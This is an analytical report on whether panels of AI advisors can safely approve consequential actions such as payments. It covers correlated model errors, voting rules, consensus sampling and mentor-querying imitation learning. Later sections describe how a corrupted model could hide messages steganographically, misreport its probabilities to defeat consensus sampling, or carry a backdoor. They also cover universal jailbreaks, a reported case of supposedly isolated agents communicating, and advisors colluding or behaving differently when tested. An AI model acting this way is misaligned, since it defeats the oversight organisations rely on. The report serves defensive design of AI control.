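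If models from one developer share more mistakes than models from different developers, an organisation can gain diversity just by buying from several companies. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Besides the studies already described, *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on product labelling for online shops. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice.

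| Source | Measure | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Identical wrong answers | 6.6 points higher (same company) | |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Identical wrong answers | 2.2 points higher (same company) | |
| *SynthAVE* | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli, MNLI | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of average errors | 0.833 | 0.825 |
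| Rozza and colleagues | Identical wrong answers above chance | 10.3 points | 11.6 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs of models on Hugging Face and about 2,500 on Helm. Many of these pairs overlap, but there are enough to detect a two-point effect. Kohli had only two pairs from the same developer, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and Rozza and colleagues had ten related pairs. Neither sample was large enough to detect such a small effect reliably, so their results do not contradict it.

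The comparisons also treat accuracy differently. Kim and colleagues compared models from the same company with equally accurate models from different ones. The others compared simple averages, in which two strong models from rival companies can look more alike than a strong and a weak model from the same company. This may explain why the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel was worth 1.93 effective votes, slightly less than an average group of seven from the original nine.

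Studies also define "related" differently. Rozza and colleagues grouped models by the lineage of their original training, whereas *SynthAVE* appears to count one model with two different prompts as two configurations. That would explain its unusually large difference, because a model given a new prompt keeps the same knowledge and gaps. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which added image recognition to the other's technology, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

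The results are consistent with each other if two versions of the same model share most of their mistakes, while separately trained models from one company share only slightly more than models from rival companies. An organisation should therefore avoid using several versions of one model, but should not expect switching companies alone to reduce shared mistakes much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

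Measuring the errors of particular models is more promising, because individual pairs vary far more than these averages do. In Kohli's panel, the lowest correlation was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Those two models are worth 1.7 independent votes, whereas Claude and Gemini are worth 1.25. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* improved both a panel's accuracy and its effective size by replacing some of the six most accurate models, which had mostly repeated each other's judgments, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd.

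Using models from several developers still protects against failures at one company, such as an outage or a court order, even if the models make the same mistakes.

### Whether faulty answer keys explain the result

Errors in an answer key can make independent models look strongly correlated. Whenever the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and each model independently errs on 3%. Each model would then seem to be right about 92% of the time, and the correlation between two models' apparent errors would be 0.59.

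*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports similar numbers from real tests of three frontier models from different providers, using datasets that record which of two answers is better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. We can't tell from these figures alone whether 5% of the labels were wrong. Faulty answer keys might also partly explain why accurate models seemed to share more errors in the study by Kim and colleagues, because the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that comes from the key.

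Some questions in these tests were flawed or ambiguous. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, one relied on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed six of 46 difficult science questions, and the paper lists flawed questions as one possible cause. Of the 51 MNLI items that Kohli's whole panel got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people chose the most popular answer.

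Still, faulty answer keys probably do not explain everything. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the key is therefore probably right, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed greatly from the key, and flagged 5.5% of them as possible errors. Removing these reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%. But their models were often wrong by a factor of more than 100, so a few bad keys could not matter much. How much faulty keys matter for accurate models will remain unknown until somebody checks the keys for the questions those models all miss.

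### Newer models and real decisions

Most of these measurements involve models that are no longer the best available. Kohli's panel used models from 2024 and 2025, and Kim and colleagues tested even older ones. Manrique and colleagues included models from 2026 but published the rate of identical mistakes only for all 15 models combined. The results for the three frontier models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* are the best evidence here on newer systems, subject to the doubts about the key.

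If those figures are right, better models make far fewer joint mistakes, but a second model still catches about the same share of the first one's mistakes. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average model was wrong on 32% of items, and the formula for joint errors predicts that two such models would both be wrong on about 19%. For the frontier models, which have an error rate of about 8%, it predicts 4.8%. In both cases, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 59% of the time. A second model would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes, whereas one that was as accurate as the frontier models but made its errors independently would catch 92%.

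The tests also ask only for a label, a number or a choice between two answers, while an advisor on consequential actions might have to read a contract, notice what is missing and decide whether a payment makes sense. The Colombian study suggests that such work is harder. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct. Manrique and colleagues did not measure whether the models made the same mistakes in these answers. The AI-written programs described earlier often failed on identical inputs, so models also share mistakes outside multiple-choice tests.

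A more serious difference is that nobody designed these questions to defeat a particular panel. An attacker can rewrite a fraudulent request until one model accepts it, and the correlations above suggest that others may then accept it too. If the attacker can test requests on copies of all the models, even models that make unrelated mistakes on ordinary questions may offer little protection. Error rates on ordinary questions therefore probably underestimate the risk that a panel will approve an attacker's request.

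### How people compare

Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate comes from a simulation that draws ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item. The simulated people are strangers who answer separately and have no consistent habits. Members of a real committee may share an employer, training and information, so their errors could easily be more correlated.

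The answer key also favours people in this comparison, because it comes from their majority. If most of the 100 people misunderstood a sentence in the same way, their misunderstanding became the right answer, and the models that understood the sentence correctly were marked wrong. The method therefore can't detect a mistake shared by most of the people, although it can detect one shared by all the models.

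Forecasts avoid this problem, since events determine the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasters' errors also share the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who independently guess 30% or 70% for each coin toss in a series would have an error correlation of 0.86, because each result affects both errors. The human figures come from different research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions, and a fair comparison would have people and models forecast the same ones.

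People's mistakes are plausibly less alike than models' mistakes, but these studies do not establish by how much. For an organisation that already has several AI advisors, it matters more whether a person would notice what the models miss. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's wrong answer, so a randomly chosen person would have disagreed with the panel on about 65% of them. This figure overstates how well people do, because the answer key again comes from the same people. But a tenth model with similar training would probably have caught far fewer of the errors.

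## Rules for combining several AI advisors

Suppose five AI advisors each recommend approving or refusing a payment. The organisation could follow the majority, require more approvals than a bare majority, let any advisor veto the payment, or refer it to a person whenever the advisors disagree. Each rule tolerates a different number of mistakes.

| Rule for five advisors | Mistaken approvals it tolerates | Mistaken refusals it tolerates |
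|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (3-of-5) | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 approval | 3 | 1 |
| Veto for any advisor | 4 | 0 |
| Referral unless all five agree | 4, if the person then refuses | 4, if the person then approves |

A majority vote suits decisions where wrongly approving an action would do about as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. Giving every advisor a veto is better for irreversible actions, but only if delay is acceptable, because one faulty or corrupted advisor can block everything. Requiring approval from four out of five advisors is stricter than a majority vote but doesn't let a single advisor block an action.

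Referral tolerates four mistakes in either direction because it adds a person as another signer, but that person's time is limited. If each advisor wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, the person has to review 23% of legitimate requests. A corrupted advisor could send every request to the person by always disagreeing with the other advisors, and a person with a long queue may start approving requests without reading them.

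None of these rules helps if all five advisors approve the same false request. Kohli's nine models were sometimes unanimously wrong, and a person who saw only the cases where they disagreed would have missed those mistakes.

### Advisors that approve too readily

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared a majority vote with a veto by a small group. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and judge whether each other's feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

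Most of the 14 models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When votes from any four models were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

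The veto was better than the majority, but it still let through more than two thirds of the bad feedback. At these rates, about 5.5% of the feedback that passes the veto is invalid, compared with 7.5% if nobody checks it. The models did only one kind of task and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer advisors may be stricter. An organisation should still measure how often its advisors refuse bad requests, because high overall accuracy can simply mean that most requests are good.

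A veto by four of 14 advisors gives the same result as an 11-of-14 threshold if every advisor answers. In this experiment, 9.7% of the judgments were missing or unusable. A missing answer counts as consent under the veto but as a refusal under the threshold. Jain and colleagues preferred the veto because missing answers hardly affected its results. For payments the threshold is safer, since under the veto an attacker could get a request approved by making some advisors crash.

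More sophisticated ways of counting votes do not help much. Kohli tried giving more accurate models more weight and using a statistical method to estimate each model's error rates from the pattern of votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

A simple vote seems to improve on a single answer for some tasks but not others. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in truthfulness across five benchmarks, even when polling took 25 times as much computation as asking once. In *SynthAVE*, however, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than any of its members, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on difficult reasoning problems, agreement between separately trained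 models can pick correct answers better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. A mathematical problem can have many wrong answers, so mistaken models often disagree with each other, whereas advisors who can only approve or refuse all give the same answer when they are mistaken.

### Consensus sampling

The rules so far assume that someone other than the AI advisors proposed the action. If an AI model also writes the text, code or plan, it may hide something in it that no reviewer can find. For example, some methods of steganography (hiding secret messages in ordinary text or images) provably leave no trace that an inspector could practically detect.

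In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare how likely each model was to produce an answer instead of inspecting the answer itself. If two models were about equally likely to produce it, it matters less whether one is malicious, because the other could easily have written the same thing.

Their procedure takes n models, a number s of models presumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Nobody has to know which models are the safe ones. Each round has three steps:

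1. Pick one of the n models at random and let it produce a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models gives to this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the result.

If the procedure rejects the candidate, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

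Take three models, two of them presumed safe, and three rounds. There are two harmless answers, A and B, and one unsafe answer, X.

| | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Average of all three | 33.3% | 36.7% | 30% |
| Average of the two smallest | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Chance of acceptance | 75% | 68% | 0% |

The third model's proposals make X the candidate in 30% of rounds, but the procedure never accepts X because the other two models give it no probability. Each round has a 25% chance of returning A, a 25% chance of returning B, and a 50% chance of failing. The procedure abstains if all three rounds fail, which happens in 12.5% of runs.

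Now suppose the second model is a copy of the third. The two smallest probabilities for X are 0% and 90%, which average 45%. The average is 10% for A and zero for B. The procedure returns X about 74% of the time and A about 17%, and abstains the remaining 9%. This is worse than picking a model at random, which would return X 60% of the time, because consensus sampling favours outputs the models have in common, and the two copies share X.

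### The guarantee and why it holds

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a harmful answer within R rounds is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. If those models each produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the risk over three rounds is at most three in 10,000, whatever the other models do. The bound holds for any definition of harm, so the organisation does not have to write one down.

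The proof is short. In any round, the chance that an answer becomes the candidate is the average of all n probabilities. The procedure then accepts it with a chance equal to the average of the s smallest divided by that same average of all n. Multiplying the two leaves

chance of returning the answer in one round = average of its s smallest probabilities

This cannot be larger than the average over any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding up this bound over all harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With R rounds, there are at most R chances to return a harmful answer.

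In the first example, the two safest models never produce X, so the limit is zero. After the replacement, the two safest are Model 1 and one of the copies, and their average risk is 45%. The limit is three times this, or 135%, so the guarantee no longer rules out anything.

The chance of abstaining is

(1 − Z)ᴿ

where Z is the average of the s smallest probabilities, added up over all possible answers. In the first example, Z is 0.5. More rounds make abstention rarer but raise the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the models improves on both sides of this trade-off in the worst case.

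### The need for overlap

Z is large only if the safe models tend to give the same answers. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 overlap by 40% + 50% = 90%. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the guarantee limits abstention to 73% of the time with three rounds. Getting that limit below 10% takes 22 rounds, which raises the harm limit to 22 times the safe models' average risk.

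The overlap between models is usually much smaller for long texts. Two models that prefer slightly different wording in every sentence will give very different probabilities to a whole page, even if they agree on the content. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained the same way overlapped little. They suggest asking for short, tightly specified answers, or having powerful models give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the text. An organisation would need models that fail differently but express good answers almost identically, and nobody has yet shown how to train them.

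Consensus sampling is more useful for producing an answer than for judging one. When models only choose between approving and refusing, overlap is easy to achieve, but the procedure adds little to an ordinary threshold. Suppose two careful models each approve a false request 1% of the time and a corrupted third always approves it. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and three rounds approves the request 1.7% of the time and abstains 12% of the time, while a simple 2-of-3 vote approves it 2.0% of the time.

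### Tests and weak points of consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images made by Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two sources produced ordinary images, while the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such images in 30 attempts. It abstained in 37% of cases with one round and never abstained with four rounds.

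This test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third always produced the same image, which the others were extremely unlikely to produce. With only 30 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, and it does not show how the procedure would do against a skilled attacker.

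The limit on harm applies to each answer separately, so small risks add up over many uses. In three rounds, a malicious model can leak at most two bits of secret information per answer, but a 67-bit card number could still leak over 34 or more answers.

The proof also assumes that each model's stated probabilities match its behaviour, which a corrupted model can violate. Suppose two safe models each give X a 1% probability, and a corrupted model always proposes X but also reports 1%. Because all three reported probabilities are equal, the procedure accepts X whenever any model proposes it. It picks the corrupted model in a third of rounds, so it returns X at least a third of the time, although the guarantee appears to limit this to 3%. An organisation therefore has to run the models and calculate the probabilities itself, rather than rely on figures from each model's developer.

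### A successor that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the s rejected candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of probabilities from the n − s models that assign it the highest probabilities.

In the worked example, this changes the result for the 12.5% of runs that would have ended without an answer. X makes up 60% of rejected candidates. If at least two of the three rejected candidates are X, the procedure keeps at least one X among its two. X then wins, because the third model gives it 90% and no model gives A or B more than 60%. The successor therefore returns X in about 8% of all runs, while the original never does.

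The risk limit in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* is the sum of two terms. The first is the number of rounds, R, multiplied by the average risk of the safe models. The second is the chance that all rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the last step returns something harmful. More rounds increase the first term but reduce the second.

In simulations, the successor returned an answer from a safe model in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the original, which abstained in 76%. By subtraction, answers from unsafe models also rose, from 12% to 23% of runs. Among runs that produced an answer, however, 77% of the successor's answers came from safe models, compared with 52% of the original's. These figures measure which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful, and the unsafe models were artificial distortions of the safe ones.

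An organisation that can treat a missing answer as a refusal should prefer the original. The successor makes sense where having no answer does significant harm and a bad answer does little. This is seldom true of actions important enough to need several signers.

### Asking a mentor when hypotheses disagree

A single program can compare several hypotheses about what a person would do, instead of combining finished models, and ask that person when the hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a human mentor this way. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every action the mentor might take in a given situation. Each time the mentor acts, hypotheses that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it.

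At each step, the program considers only the leading hypotheses. It ranks them by weight, and a hypothesis counts as leading if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. A smaller α makes the program more cautious, because it then takes more hypotheses seriously. The program then calculates

- chance of taking an action = the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it,
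- chance of asking the mentor = 1 − the sum of these lowest probabilities.

Suppose one leading hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to the mentor approving a payment and 10% to the mentor refusing it, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The program approves with 60% probability, refuses with 10% probability and asks the mentor the remaining 30% of the time. If one hypothesis assigns 100% to approval and another assigns 100% to refusal, the program always asks.

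Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. The clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The program began with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs, it asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, for about 4% of its roughly 12,300 recommendations. No client quit in any run.

They also prove that the program's chance of asking the mentor tends towards zero, and that the true hypothesis very probably stays among the leading ones. While it does, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the mentor always acted also remains unlikely when the program acts. This matters for rare disasters, which a small error in imitation could otherwise cause. But the proven bounds are loose. One theorem bounds the sum of the cubed chances of asking, and for the travel agent this bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all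 hypotheses start with equal weight. The simulation is much better evidence that the mentor would soon have less to do.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

All these results assume that the mentor's real behaviour is one of the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often infeasible, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They consider it plausible that a close approximation would be good enough, but have not proved it.

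Suppose the mentor refuses every payment to a supplier whose bank details changed that week, and none of the hypotheses takes bank details into account. One leading hypothesis gives such a payment a 97% chance of approval, and another gives it 99%. The program then has a 97% chance of approving the payment, a 1% chance of refusing it and a 2% chance of asking the mentor. On average, it would approve nearly 50 of these payments before asking about one. The mentor's refusal would then reduce the weight of some hypotheses, but none of the others would include the rule about bank details.

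If a panel of AI advisors refers only its disagreements to a person, that person never sees the cases in which all the advisors are confidently wrong. An organisation can partly correct this by also referring a random sample of the unanimous decisions. If it refers one in 20, a mistake that recurs every day will probably reach the person within a few weeks. Sampling won't prevent a single large theft, so the largest payments should require a person's approval whatever the advisors recommend.

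### Shared error, one misleading input and coordination

Several advisors can approve the same false request for different reasons. One is a shared error, which nobody intends. For example, advisors that learned from similar material may misread the same contract clause. The correlations measured between models describe this kind of failure, and an organisation can estimate how often it occurs by testing its advisors on ordinary requests.

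An attacker can also write one input that misleads every advisor, as the altered web page at Bybit misled three executives. The input might be a well-forged invoice or a "universal" jailbreak, a text that gets many different models to ignore their safety training. Kalai and colleagues warn that consensus sampling therefore gives little protection against universal jailbreaks. It protects better against a backdoor, a hidden instruction planted in a model during training, because the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models.

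Advisors might also deliberately coordinate to approve a request that some or all of them recognise as false, because approving it serves a common aim. Running them on separate computers may not be enough to prevent this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated and acted together (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems). Advisors that coordinate count as one signer, however different their training or however rarely they make the same honest mistakes. They could also answer every test correctly and coordinate only on a request that matters to them.

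### Partial remedies

Giving each advisor different evidence makes a single misleading input less effective. If only one of three advisors sees the invoice, a forged invoice directly misleads only that advisor. The theory of deliberately different methods supports this, but none of the studies of AI panels described here tested it. However, an advisor with less information will probably make more mistakes and refuse more legitimate requests.

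Sealed answers prevent advisors from copying each other. Each advisor commits to a recommendation before seeing the others, for example by publishing a hash of its answer combined with a random number. Some evidence suggests that conferring does not always improve answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model revise their estimates together, the answers converged without becoming more accurate. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal, 2025) compared several ways for models to deliberate, and its results challenge the assumption that a more complex process produces better answers. However, sealing cannot make advisors more independent than they already are.

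Once the advisors' answers are revealed, discussion can still help if it focuses on the reasons for a disagreement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a system that finds where the models' reasoning diverges and compares the competing steps at that point. It was up to five percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Its training included cases where the majority was wrong, so that it would learn to side with a well-argued minority. The method cannot help when every advisor has made the same mistake, because there is no divergence to examine.

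A check that does not use AI can catch such a mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contrast the poor results of polling with mathematics and programming, where outside checks can reliably filter out wrong answers. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) tests such a check on business records, such as whether a warehouse has dispatched an order. A simple program reads the original record and enters its value without asking any model to agree, so a panel that has talked itself into a false belief cannot outvote it. At Resolv, a fixed limit on how many tokens a deposit could yield would have worked in the same way. These checks cover only what somebody can define exactly, such as whether an account number matches the one on file, and not judgments such as whether a consultant's report was worth the fee.

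Requiring a human signer is the most direct safeguard against models that fail or act together. People's errors are plausibly less alike than models' errors, but none of these studies measured how many wrongful approvals a required human signer prevents when added to an AI panel. The signer should preferably decide before seeing the advisors' recommendations, because a unanimous panel primes the signer just as the first nurse's answer primes the second nurse.

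Test cases with known answers have the best evidence behind them. Jain and colleagues used feedback that experts had marked as valid or invalid to calculate how often each model accepts each kind, and then corrected the panel's results accordingly. The corrected results estimated the share of a new model's feedback that was valid to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the best veto rule. The experts took about 200 hours to mark the feedback of five models. The method estimates how often feedback is wrong but does not identify which items are wrong, so an organisation could use it to decide whether to trust a panel but not whether to approve a particular payment.

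### What a claim of comparable assurance would have to show

Three independent signers who each approve one false request in 100 will all approve only one false request in a million. To show with 95% confidence that three AI advisors are as reliable together, an organisation would have to give them about three million false requests and see no joint approvals. Multiplying the advisors' individual error rates is not enough, because this assumes that they err independently, which is what the organisation is trying to show.

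AI advisors have the advantage of being faster to test than a human panel. Planting thousands of false requests among a human panel's ordinary work would take decades, whereas AI advisors could probably answer that many in a day. Writing thousands of realistic and sufficiently different frauds is harder, but the variety is necessary because three million small variations of one forged invoice would show only that the advisors recognise that invoice.

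The tests would also have to include an attacker who adapts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that average performance can hide systematic failures that an adversary could exploit. It therefore requires a limit on an AI checker's chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the other side uses. Two of its tests go partway by instructing a model to defend a wrong answer. No finite set of tests can cover every strategy, so a credible claim would state what the attacker could do, for instance whether they had copies of the advisors and how often they could try. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The organisation could block a requester after a few refusals, but this wouldn't stop someone who practises on copies.

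The claim would have to cover the whole system, including each advisor's instructions and the program that counts their answers, because anyone who can change that program can approve a request without deceiving any advisor. The organisation would need to repeat the tests whenever a developer updates a model, since an update could introduce the same weakness into several advisors. It should also give the same requests to human signers working under their usual conditions, and compare how often each panel approves false requests and refuses legitimate ones. Otherwise it might reject an AI panel for mistakes that its own directors make just as often.

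Good test results are weak evidence against deliberate coordination, because the advisors could behave differently during a test. An organisation that cannot rule out such coordination needs a limit that holds even if every AI advisor approves, such as a required human signature or a maximum amount that a separate program enforces.
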